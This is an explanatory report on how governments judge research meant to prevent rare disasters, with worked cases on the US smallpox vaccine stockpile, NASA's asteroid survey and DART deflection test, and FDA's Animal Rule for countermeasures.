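# How funders assess research meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened

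## Why success cannot be observed and what funders measure instead

Governments and foundations fund research meant to prevent rare disasters or limit their harm. This includes searches for asteroids that could hit Earth, vaccines against biological weapons, earthquake prediction and, more recently, AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Funders can judge a road safety program by comparing deaths before and after it starts, but a disaster that has not happened has caused no deaths to count. For research on such disasters, they instead consider how many asteroids astronomers have found, how a vaccine performs in animals, what specialists think of the work, or what earlier grants produced.

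The US government stockpiles smallpox vaccine, although vaccination campaigns eradicated the disease decades ago and an outbreak today would probably have to start with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, runs the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and devices for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear emergencies). In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, ASPR (2026) put the inventory at $11.9 billion and the current year's budget at $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2023) found that the health department committed three-quarters of its countermeasure spending outside COVID-19 to smallpox and anthrax between fiscal years 2015 and 2021.

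### Outputs, outcomes and counterfactuals

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, publishes official definitions of outputs and outcomes. Its *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011) defines outputs as "the direct products and services delivered by a program" and outcomes as the results of those products and services. The updated glossary, *Program Evaluation* (2021), keeps the distinction and describes outcomes as the desired results. For the stockpile, the output is vaccine in cold storage and the outcome is deaths avoided in an outbreak.

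Saying that a program avoided deaths requires a comparison. GAO calls a study of a program's net effect an impact evaluation. It compares the program's outcomes with an estimate of what would have happened without the program, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose an outbreak would kill 10,000 people without a vaccine stockpile and 2,000 with it. The stockpile would avoid 8,000 deaths, but hospital records would show only the 2,000 that occurred, and someone would have to estimate the 10,000. That estimate is difficult because manufacturers would start making doses once the outbreak began even if there were no stockpile, though slowly and with scarce raw materials. The stockpile's value is therefore the harm it prevents by avoiding that delay.

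A proxy measure is something observable now that a funder uses in place of an outcome it cannot observe. *Performance Measurement Challenges and Strategies* (2003), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, recommends finding good proxies by taking any number a program reports and repeatedly asking why it matters. For a vaccine stockpile, the questions lead from dollars to doses, then to people vaccinated in time, and finally to infections and deaths prevented. Auditors can check the dollars and doses at any time. An exercise can give some idea of how fast the vaccine would reach people, but without an outbreak, nobody can observe the infections and deaths prevented.

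Agencies blur these categories. ASPR reports that its inventory records were 99.9% accurate in 2025, against a target of 97%, and labels the figure an "outcome". OMB, however, lists accuracy as an attribute of outputs. ASPR's label could lead a reader of the budget to mistake accurate records for evidence of protection.

### Three obstacles

The catastrophe a program prepares for may never happen. If smallpox never returns, the vaccine stockpile will have prevented no smallpox deaths, and a stockpile of useless vaccine would have the same record. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) noted that the natural target for programs against terrorism or nuclear accidents is "all-or-nothing", meaning that a program counts as a success as long as nothing terrible happens, regardless of what it cost or how close the country came to disaster.

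The event may also reveal a program's flaws too late for anyone to correct them. Mpox, a less deadly relative of smallpox, tested the US smallpox vaccine stockpile in 2022. When doctors reported the first US case on May 18, the stockpile had 2,400 doses of JYNNEOS, the newer and safer smallpox vaccine, according to GAO's *Federal Mpox Response*. Some 20 million doses had expired, according to a New York Times count cited in Endpoints News' *US considers use of expired monkeypox vaccines amid rising demand for doses*. The government also had an older live vaccine, in amounts meant for the entire population, but it can be dangerous for people with weakened immune systems, and the outbreak disproportionately affected people with HIV. Officials learned that they had the wrong mix of doses when they could do little except stretch the supply and ask whether some of the expired stock was still usable.

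Research is easier to assess when its results are only delayed. OMB gives the example of the search for life on Mars, where managers can track milestones such as building and launching a spacecraft while they wait. The mission will eventually either reach Mars or fail to, whereas a stockpile can meet every milestone without anyone learning whether it would work when needed.

If the event does not happen, nobody knows whether the program helped, and sometimes the effect is unknown even when the event does happen. US mpox cases peaked in early August 2022, about when a White House team took over the response. The Government Accountability Office said only that the decline probably had a variety of causes, possibly including the new team.

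Government programs often lack good evidence of results. GAO noted in 2004 that when OMB began rating federal programs in the early 2000s, it rated almost half "results not demonstrated". Most of those programs could have collected better data, but a program meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened has no data on the final outcome to collect.

### What a quiet record is worth

The absence of a disaster since a prevention program began is only weak evidence that the program works, as a short calculation shows.

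Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking in any year, independent of other years, and a program that works cuts this to 0.5%. If the program does nothing, the chance of twenty years without the disaster is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If it works, the chance is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Twenty years without the disaster are therefore about 1.1 times as likely if the program works, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An evaluator who started out 50% confident that the program works would end up about 52.5% confident.

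| Quiet years | Chance if the program does nothing | Chance if it halves the risk | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 457 | 1% | 10% | 10 |

A ratio of 10, which counts as strong evidence on conventional scales, takes about 457 years without a disaster. Even a successful program would probably not go that long without one, since at 0.5% a year the chance of at least one disaster in 457 years is about 90%. A program that removed the risk completely would still have a ratio of only 1.2 after twenty years, and would need 229 years to reach 10.

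A disaster is also weak evidence of whether a program works. The chance of at least one disaster in twenty years is 18% if the program does nothing and 9.5% if it works, a ratio of about 1.9. That ratio is far too small to show that the program failed, although a disaster is enough to end it politically.

These figures overstate how much a quiet record can show, because they treat the 1% risk as known. If the threat was exaggerated and the true risk was always 0.1%, the chance of twenty quiet years is 98%, compared with 90% if the threat was serious and the program worked. Quiet years therefore slightly favor the sceptic's view that the money was unnecessary.

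A vaccine stockpile reduces deaths in an outbreak but, unless it deters an attacker, does not affect whether an outbreak starts. If it has no deterrent effect, years without an outbreak are equally likely whether the stockpile is good, bad or nonexistent. However many such years pass, they provide no evidence of its quality (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1).

One option is to count events that happen more often than the disaster. OMB described this approach at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors. From 1999 to 2003, the commission met all its main goals of no reactor accidents, no deaths from acute radiation exposure and no sabotage, but this gave its overseers very little information. So it also set annual goals that it could miss, including no more than one "precursor" event, meaning a close call that might have led to an accident.

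Counting close calls can provide much more evidence than counting accidents. Suppose close calls arrive at random, on average once a year under poor regulation and once every two years under good regulation. Ten close calls in twenty years would then be about 21 times as probable under good regulation as under poor regulation. Twenty years of close calls can therefore show whether regulation is good when centuries without accidents would not, provided that whatever halves the close calls also halves the accidents.

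### Four methods and what each must assume

Close calls, asteroid counts and national preparedness scores are all proxy measures. Using any proxy assumes that it moves with the outcome and will still do so in a disaster. OMB therefore asked agencies to demonstrate the link, for instance with a model, and to use several proxies where failure would be catastrophic. The link between doses in storage and lives saved depends on state and local health departments. When GAO surveyed 62 jurisdictions about COVID-19 and mpox, they reported trouble understanding what the stockpile held and coordinating their requests and deliveries, problems that a count of doses would not show.

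A substitute test uses a stand-in for the feared event, such as an infected animal, a harmless asteroid or an exercise. Its users must assume that the result carries over to the real event. Nobody can run a trial of a new vaccine against smallpox in people, so regulators have licensed the newer vaccines by comparing their antibody levels and protection in animals with those of older vaccines. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) notes that no one knows what level of antibody protects a person against smallpox. Mpox offered a closer substitute. Two doses of JYNNEOS were 66% to 86% effective against it in the studies that the National Academies cite. These studies are better evidence than antibody levels because they measured protection in people, but they concern a different virus, in an outbreak that spread largely through sexual contact. The National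 Academies could not say how far the size or route of exposure had affected the result.

Funders can also ask an expert panel to judge the quality or likely value of the work, as funders of AI alignment grants do. For the smallpox review, the National Academies assembled 14 people with backgrounds ranging from virology and vaccine production to ethics and risk assessment. The panel concluded that decades of investment had brought "significant benefits for smallpox preparedness", while the threat itself remained "of uncertain size and scope". A funder who relies on such a verdict must assume that specialists can accurately judge an outcome they have never seen. Few practicing American doctors have ever seen a smallpox patient, and no panel has been able to check its opinion of the modern stockpile against an outbreak. Panelists may also lack independence, since the people who know a small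 field best often work in it. OMB suggested changing the evaluators from time to time.

A retrospective review examines what a grant or program achieved after the money is spent. Reviewers must assume that they can reconstruct what would have happened otherwise and that the past case resembles the one they fear. For its mpox review, GAO visited 14 jurisdictions, interviewed 18 outside organizations and read the health department's reports on emergencies since 2005. It cautioned that the experiences of the 14 jurisdictions might not hold elsewhere. Such reviews are better at finding breakdowns, which leave documents and witnesses, than at measuring benefit. They also have no effect unless someone acts on them. Of the more than 150 recommendations GAO had made to the department on leading emergency responses, 86 were still open in December 2023.

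### Goodhart's law

A funder can make a sound proxy less reliable by adopting it. This problem is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, relying on its past relationship with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down, and the worst affected seemed to be those for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart called the remark a humorous throwaway line and recommended the 1984 reprint of the conference paper, in *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the best source for it. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a paraphrase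 by others.

Some proxies mislead even when nobody is trying to game them. OMB gave the example of the Coast Guard, which might judge its work against smuggling by the amount of drugs it seizes. If smugglers ship far more, both seizures and the amount getting through can rise. Crews who know that seizures count may also start to favor easy seizures over patrols that would deter smugglers, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

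The stockpile's training figures show how poorly a number can measure what it is meant to. ASPR aimed to train 1,500 people in 2025 and reported 29,354. Of these, 25,626 were YouTube views of videos about Federal Medical Stations, a capability that the stockpile retired the same year. ASPR disclosed this in a footnote, and the 3,728 people who took virtual or in-person courses were enough to beat the target, so nothing suggests that anyone deliberately inflated the figure. But a manager under pressure to report a higher number could easily have done so by counting video views.

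In most fields, people eventually see the outcome and can tell whether a proxy has gone wrong. If a school teaches to the test, employers notice that its graduates cannot do the work. A smallpox stockpile gets no such test until an outbreak, so its managers could meet every target for decades without learning that the targets no longer measured preparedness. Using several proxies at once, as OMB advised for catastrophic risks, makes it harder to meet the targets without improving preparedness. It does not help if all the proxies depend on the same untested assumption, such as that the vaccine would stop smallpox in people.

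## NASA's asteroid survey and deflection test

Planetary defense is the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. NASA leads it in the United States and measures progress mainly by the share of dangerous asteroids that astronomers have found. This is a better proxy than most because once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually tell whether it will hit Earth in the next hundred years, whereas nobody can predict when a smallpox outbreak will start.

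In 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every asteroid and comet over 1 kilometer across whose orbit crosses Earth's. An impact by one of these could affect the whole planet. By July 2014 NASA had found 862 near-Earth objects of that size, about 95% of the estimated total, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). (A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose path comes within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit.)

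Congress had by then set a harder goal. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. NASA missed the deadline. As of April 2025, it estimated that it had found about 45% of them, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

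The 2014 audit includes NASA's estimates of how often objects of different sizes hit Earth:

| Diameter | Energy released (megatons of TNT) | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 m | Over 5 | 250–500 years |
| Over 140 m | About 150 | 5,000 years |
| Over 300 m | About 2,000 | 25,000 years |
| Over 1,000 m | Over 100,000 | 1 million years |

The 140-meter limit leaves out most of the impacts that will occur. In 2013 an 18-meter object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Such events happen every 30 to 40 years, and NASA could reach its 90% target without finding any of the objects that cause them.

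### How astronomers estimate survey completeness

Survey completeness is the number of asteroids found divided by the number that exist. Astronomers have to estimate how many exist, and NASA does this by counting the asteroids in part of the sky and extrapolating to the whole population.

Astronomers can estimate how complete an asteroid catalogue is by counting rediscoveries. If a new search detects 100 asteroids and 45 are already in the catalogue, then the catalogue contains about 45% of the population, assuming the search is equally likely to detect any asteroid. If the catalogue lists 11,250 asteroids, the estimated total is 11,250 ÷ 0.45, or 25,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

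The trouble is that no search is equally likely to detect every asteroid. Bright ones are easier to see, so earlier surveys probably found them and the new search will probably find them again. This makes the catalogue look more complete than it is. The invented population below is half bright and half dark:

| | Bright | Dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids that exist | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
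| Already in the catalogue | 350 | 100 | 450 |
| Detected by the new search | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Detected and already in the catalogue | 210 | 10 | 220 |

The catalogue contains 45% of the asteroids, but 220 of the 350 detections are rediscoveries, which suggests 63%. To correct this overestimate, astronomers simulate a population of asteroids, calculate which ones each telescope would have seen, and adjust the simulated population until it matches the real detections. The result depends on how well they understand their telescopes and what they assume about undetected asteroids.

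A search that does not depend on brightness would remove the bias. If the new search detected 30% of each group in the table, it would find 300 asteroids, including 135 rediscoveries, and give the correct estimate of 45%. An infrared telescope comes closer to this because it detects heat, and dark asteroids absorb sunlight and glow in infrared. Telescopes on the ground, most of which work in visible light, have found 97% of the known objects over 140 meters, so the current catalogue probably favors bright ones.

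Astronomers also have to estimate which asteroids are over 140 meters. In visible light a small, shiny asteroid looks the same as a large, dull one. The standard formula is

D = (1,329 km ÷ √p) × 10^(−H/5)

where D is the diameter, H is the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance (a lower number means brighter) and p is the share of light it reflects. An asteroid with an H of 22 is about 140 meters across if it reflects 14% of the light, 106 meters if it reflects 25%, and 237 meters if it reflects 5%. Whether it counts toward the goal can therefore depend on an assumption about its surface.

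A new estimate of the asteroid population changes the survey's completeness even if nobody finds another asteroid. With 11,250 objects found out of an estimated 25,000, roughly NASA's position, completeness is 45%. If astronomers revised the total to 20,000, completeness would rise to 56%, and at 30,000 it would fall to 37.5%.

NASA's own record contains a larger discrepancy than either of these. The 2014 audit put completeness at about 10%. The 2025 audit put it at 24% for September 2014, the month of the earlier audit, and did not explain the difference. New discoveries cannot account for two figures for the same year, so NASA must have changed how it estimated the total number of asteroids or their sizes, or one of the figures was out of date. Completeness rose by either 35 or 21 percentage points by April 2025, depending on which starting figure is right.

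Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, is less of a threat to NASA's asteroid survey than to most programs. The Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, publishes its data, so other astronomers can check that a claimed asteroid exists. The estimated total number of asteroids is harder to check, and a small change to it can affect the estimated share found more than a year of discoveries does.

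### From asteroids found to deaths avoided

Completeness treats every object over 140 meters alike, although a 1-kilometer asteroid would release more than 600 times as much energy as a 140-meter one. NASA asked two groups of specialists, known as science definition teams, to estimate what a better survey would be worth in lives. They reported in 2003 and 2017. The core of the calculation, for each range of sizes, is

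expected deaths per year = impacts per year × average deaths per impact × share of asteroids not yet found

Analysts calculate the number of impacts from the estimated number of asteroids. To estimate deaths, they simulate impacts at random points on a map of the world's population and work out the damage from blast, tsunamis and, for the largest objects, effects on the climate. They then add up the results for all sizes, put a dollar value on the deaths a survey would avoid, and compare that value with the survey's cost.

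The estimated value of NASA's asteroid survey depends heavily on the assumed death toll. NASA expects an impact by an object over 140 meters once every 5,000 years. If the average impact would kill 200,000 people, the expected toll is 40 deaths a year. Finding 90% of the asteroids instead of 45% would reduce the remaining risk from 22 expected deaths a year to 4, avoiding 900 deaths over fifty years. If a $1.6 billion telescope made the difference, each death avoided would cost about $1.8 million. US agencies often value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the telescope would be well worth its price. If the average impact killed only 20,000 people, each death avoided would cost about $18 million, and the telescope would not be worth its price by the same standard. No such impact has ever hit a city, so the death toll estimates come entirely from models.

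The 2003 team concluded that the benefits of a new survey far exceeded its cost, which it estimated at roughly $240 million to $400 million depending on the telescopes. It proposed finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects over 140 meters. Congress adopted both figures but set a target for the number of asteroids found, although the team had recommended stating future goals in terms of the risk removed. The 2017 team kept the 140-meter goal and used newer simulations, which made tsunamis look much less dangerous than they had in 2003. Like completeness, the estimated benefit of finding an asteroid can therefore change without new observations.

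The calculation also assumes that nobody dies from an asteroid once astronomers have found it. This is true of nearly all asteroids because they were never going to hit Earth, so finding them just removes uncertainty. A discovery saves lives only in the rare case that the asteroid is on a collision course and governments can deflect it or evacuate people in time.

### What the audits of 2014 and 2025 found

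NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, has audited the asteroid program twice. The 2014 audit examined how the program spent its money and looked closely at the ten awards over $900,000 that the program funded in fiscal year 2013. The budget had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, but a single official still ran the program. In 2013 that official oversaw 64 grants, purchase orders and other awards, and had a major say in every stage from making an award to evaluating the work. The auditors thought this made error or fraud more likely. They also found that NASA had recently given $6.5 million over five years to a search program called LINEAR, even though LINEAR's ability to detect asteroids had declined steeply.

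The auditors recommended a formal program with a strategic plan, a schedule and cost estimates, and a study of how many staff the program needed. NASA agreed and set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016.

For the 2025 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General interviewed NASA officials and staff at two observatories, read internal plans and published research, and compared NASA's planetary defense strategy with GAO's list of good practices for agencies that work together. The new office was responsible for much of a strategy with 8 goals and 42 action items, but it had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and part-time staff. The budget for finding and tracking asteroids was $41 million, almost the same as in 2014 before adjusting for inflation. Two internal NASA studies had already identified the staffing problem. One was never released because its authors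 expected senior managers to object, and the other had led to no changes.

The auditors found little or no means of measuring progress on four of the eight goals. One aim in the strategy was to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation", with no target or date. They cited the 90% target for 2020 as an example of a good goal because it has a measure, a number and a deadline. NASA had missed that target by half, but the shortfall was easy to see.

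They made six recommendations, including stable funding for NASA's next asteroid telescope, a long-term plan for the program, a better management structure and a way to track progress on each goal. NASA accepted five in full and one in part.

Like GAO's mpox review, both audits are better evidence about management than about results. The 2025 auditors attributed the rise in completeness from 24% to 45% largely to NASA's reforms. But by their own figures, astronomers found nearly 500 objects over 140 meters in 2014, before the reforms, and only about 400 in 2024. Completeness would have risen about as much if surveys had continued at the 2014 rate. The reforms may have prevented a larger decline in discoveries as telescopes aged, but the audit includes no estimate of what would have happened without them.

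The auditors also did not test the population estimate behind the 45%, or ask whether the money for finding 140-meter asteroids would do more good if NASA spent it on finding smaller ones. They took the goal from Congress and the estimate from NASA. This is normal for an audit, but it means that a clean report would show that the search was well run and leave open whether NASA should have been running a different one.

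### NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory

If 25,000 objects over 140 meters exist, NASA needs to find about 11,000 more to reach 90%. At the 2024 rate of 400 a year, that would take until the early 2050s, and probably longer, since the remaining asteroids are the hardest to see.

NASA is relying on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to speed up its asteroid survey. The telescope should find dark asteroids and ones that approach from the direction of the Sun, which telescopes on the ground can hardly see. NASA requires it to bring the survey to at least two-thirds complete within 5 years and aims for 90% within 12. These targets cover potentially hazardous asteroids, whose orbits come especially close to Earth's, while the 2005 law covers all near-Earth objects over 140 meters. NASA could therefore reach the telescope's target before the one Congress set.

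In 2021 NASA planned to launch the telescope in 2026 at a total cost of up to $991 million. It then received less money than planned, and in 2022 it moved the launch to no later than June 2028 and raised the cost to about $1.6 billion. GAO (2026) reported no cost or schedule overrun against that plan. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready. If NEO Surveyor launches on time and takes the full 12 years, it will reach 90% around 2040, twenty years after the legal deadline.

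The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will also find many asteroids as it repeatedly photographs the southern sky over ten years, although the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy paid for it mainly to do astronomy. About ten hours of observing for its first images, released in June 2025, revealed 2,104 previously unknown asteroids, seven of them near-Earth objects.

The 2025 auditors expected the two telescopes to increase detections tenfold, and were concerned about the follow-up observations this would require. A first sighting gives only a rough orbit, so other telescopes have to observe the asteroid again before anyone can say whether it is dangerous. The telescopes that do this are old and short of staff. Pan-STARRS in Hawaii, one of the most productive surveys, needs two new cameras. The largest radar dish that tracks asteroids, at Goldstone in California, was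 due to close for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. A funder that looked only at completeness could easily neglect follow-up work, because it adds no new asteroids to the catalogue.

### DART as a substitute test

In September 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The target was Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. The spacecraft, DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test), weighed 580 kilograms and hit at 6.1 kilometers a second, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). DART hit an actual asteroid of a size that NASA worries about, so it was a more realistic substitute test than infecting animals to test a vaccine for people.

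NASA chose a pair of asteroids because the effect of the impact would be easy to measure. Such a collision changes an asteroid's speed by only millimeters per second, which would take a long time to show up in an orbit around the Sun. But Dimorphos orbited Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes (Greenwood, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). The pair dims slightly whenever one passes in front of the other, so telescopes on Earth could time the orbit before and after the impact.

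Before the impact, NASA defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The actual change was about 33 minutes, 27 times that minimum.

To apply this result to other asteroids, researchers use the momentum factor, beta (β). It compares the momentum the asteroid gained with the momentum the spacecraft brought. If the spacecraft hits head-on,

β = (M × Δv) ÷ (m × U)

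where M is the mass of the asteroid, Δv is its change in speed, m is the mass of the spacecraft and U is the speed of the impact. If the asteroid simply absorbs the spacecraft, β is 1. If the impact also throws rock backward, the recoil pushes the asteroid further and β is above 1.

The change in speed follows from the change in the orbit. For a small push along the direction of travel, the orbital period changes by about three times the percentage that the speed does. Thirty-three minutes is 4.6% of the original period, so the speed changed by about 1.5%. Dimorphos was moving around Didymos at about 17.5 centimeters a second, which makes the change about 2.7 millimeters a second. With an estimated mass of 4.3 billion kilograms,

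β = (4,300,000,000 × 0.0027) ÷ (580 × 6,100) ≈ 3.3

In the DART team's more detailed calculation, which accounted for the angles of the impact and the debris, Dimorphos gained about 3.6 times the momentum that the spacecraft delivered. The debris therefore pushed Dimorphos more than twice as hard as the spacecraft did.

The 73-second threshold was also easy to meet. If no rock had flown off, the orbit would still have changed by about nine minutes, more than seven times what NASA required. Meeting the threshold showed that a spacecraft could steer itself into a small asteroid and that astronomers could measure the result, both real achievements. But NASA would have declared success even if the push had been far too weak to be useful in an emergency.

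Even the push that DART achieved would take about 25 years to move an asteroid like Dimorphos by the radius of Earth. On an asteroid orbiting the Sun, a change of 2.7 millimeters a second along its path shifts its position by roughly 250 kilometers a year. A heavier or faster spacecraft, or several of them, could do it sooner, but the method is most useful for asteroids that astronomers find decades ahead. The survey and deflection therefore depend on each other for their value.

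The value of β is also less certain than it looks. Nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos, so the DART team assumed a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic meter. For densities from 1,500 to 3,300, β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9.

Even a precise value of β for Dimorphos would be little help in predicting β for other asteroids. How much rock an impact throws off depends on how strong and porous the surface is, whether the spacecraft hits a boulder, and how strongly gravity holds the debris. One test cannot show how much β varies among asteroids, so someone planning a real mission might have to assume that β is only 1 and send more than three times as much momentum as the DART result would suggest.

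The effect of an impact also depends on the asteroid's size. Apophis, a 370-meter asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in 2029, would have about 15 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density. If β were also the same, an identical impact would change its speed by about a fifteenth as much. The same impact could break up a much smaller asteroid, which might help or might leave several pieces heading for Earth.

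NASA has not tested any other deflection method in space, such as a nuclear explosion or a spacecraft that slowly pulls an asteroid off course with its gravity. The 2025 auditors warned that, under the budget plans at the time, NASA risked launching no new planetary defense missions after NEO Surveyor.

### What Hera has found

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a spacecraft called Hera to study the effects of DART's impact. Hera reached the two asteroids in late 2026, and ESA released its first images of Dimorphos in November. Researchers had disagreed about whether they would find a crater, a change of shape or an asteroid that looked much the same. According to YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), a copy of ESA's announcement, a crater the size of a sports stadium spans one side and has flattened it, while the rest of the surface looks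 as it did before.

Dimorphos used to keep the same face toward Didymos, as the Moon does toward Earth, but it now tumbles chaotically. Hera also found hundreds of boulders moving around the two asteroids. The team had not expected them and will have to allow for them as the spacecraft moves closer.

These findings matter because the deflection was larger than models had predicted, as Astronomy Now notes. Researchers can adjust a model to produce a 33-minute change in several ways, such as by making the asteroid weaker or lighter. A good model now has to reproduce the crater and the tumbling too, which should rule out some of those adjustments. Hera can also measure the mass of Dimorphos, the largest source of uncertainty in β. According to Greenwood, Hera was due to move closer in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior.

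This will make the models more reliable for asteroids like Dimorphos. Testing whether they also work for a solid or metallic asteroid would take another impact.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4 as a test of the warning system

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's rules require it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies when an object over 10 meters across has at least a 1% chance of impact. The probability passed 1% on January 27, 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, sent its first formal warning to the United Nations, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

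The chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth rose above 3% before new observations reduced it to almost nothing in February 2025. Its chance of hitting the Moon later reached 4.3% (Parolari, 2026, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*). In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out an impact on either for at least a hundred years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

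It is normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise and then collapse, though this can look like a mistake. After the first few observations, astronomers can only say that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a long line, and Earth might cover 1% of that line. More observations shorten the line. If Earth is still on it, Earth covers a larger share and the probability rises. Eventually the line usually becomes short enough to miss Earth altogether, and the probability falls to zero.

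The episode tested the first steps in a response. Astronomers detected the asteroid, calculated the risk, sent the warnings and withdrew them when the danger had passed. The outcome is only weak evidence about whether the probabilities were right. A miss was 97% likely if the true chance of impact was 3%, and would still have been 70% likely if the system had badly underestimated the danger and the true chance was 30%. Checking the forecasts properly would take many such cases.

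Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 two days after it had passed Earth, so if it had been on a collision course in December 2024, there would have been no warning. They had also discovered 2019 OK on the day it flew by and 2020 LD only after it had passed, and both came closer to Earth than the Moon is. At about 61 meters across, 2024 YR4 is too small to count toward NASA's 90% goal, even though it set off the first formal warning.

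NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency hold tabletop exercises in which officials respond to an invented asteroid impact. They practice decisions no government has had to make about a real one, such as whether to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city. The agencies held five exercises between 2013 and 2025. After the first, participants recommended a permanent working group on asteroid threats, which the government later set up. The exercises can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but officials who approve an imaginary mission do not have to find the money for it or answer for it if it fails.

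## US drugs and vaccines approved on animal evidence

It would be unethical to test in people whether a drug works against anthrax or smallpox, because researchers would have to infect healthy volunteers and leave some untreated for comparison. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and inhaled anthrax often kills even with treatment. Real attacks can't easily provide this evidence either. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, too few for a trial, and no doctor would have withheld antibiotics from half of them.

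The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after trials in people show that it works. The US Army ran into this requirement with pyridostigmine, a drug that protects monkeys against the nerve gas soman. In 1988 FDA told the Army that it had no procedure for approving a drug on animal evidence (Aebersold, 2011, *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*). Soldiers still took pyridostigmine under orders in the 1991 Gulf War, after FDA waived the requirement for their consent. Some veterans later blamed the drug for unexplained illnesses.

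The Army applied for approval in 1996, offering a blood test as a stand-in for survival. FDA officials disagreed about whether such evidence could ever be enough. Paul Leber, whose division reviewed the drug, argued that nobody could reasonably predict benefit from a stand-in until studies in people had shown that the stand-in did predict benefit. His superior, Robert Temple, thought animal data might be enough in principle but agreed that the Army had not made its case. In May 2002 FDA adopted a position close to Temple's when it issued the Animal Rule, which allows it to approve some drugs and vaccines on animal evidence.

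### How BARDA pays for products with no market

A company that develops an anthrax drug has almost no customers unless there is an attack, so the government pays for much of the development and then buys the product. The National Institutes of Health funds early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), created within ASPR in December 2006, funds the later stages. BARDA also hires laboratories that can work safely with dangerous germs and advises companies on their applications to FDA, but it cannot approve products.

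A separate fund, Project BioShield, pays for purchases. Congress gave it $825 million in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025). The industry group asked for $1 billion for fiscal year 2026. Richard Hughes IV, a lawyer and former executive at the vaccine maker Moderna, described BARDA's main role as "gap filling" in Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. mRNA Cuts Threaten Vaccine Development, Crisis Response*. He meant that it supports research that matters in a pandemic but might not attract private investors.

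### What the Animal Rule requires

According to *U.S. FDA Regulatory Framework* (McDermott, 2025), the FDA can use the Animal Rule only when a product has no other route to approval. The smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS had another route, a comparison of the antibodies it produced with those produced by an older vaccine. To qualify, a product must also treat or prevent a serious or life-threatening condition caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substance that kills or permanently disables. Exposing volunteers to the substance must be unethical, and studying the product after an accident or attack must not have been feasible.

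The company still has to show in people that the product is safe. FDA can then accept animal studies as proof that it works if they meet four conditions, which appear in FDA's *Animal Rule Information*:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or reduces that harm.
2. The product works in more than one animal species that scientists expect to respond as people would. One species is enough if researchers know it well enough to predict the human response from it.
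3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
4. Data from animals and people allow FDA to choose a dose that should work in people.

The standard is that the product is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans".

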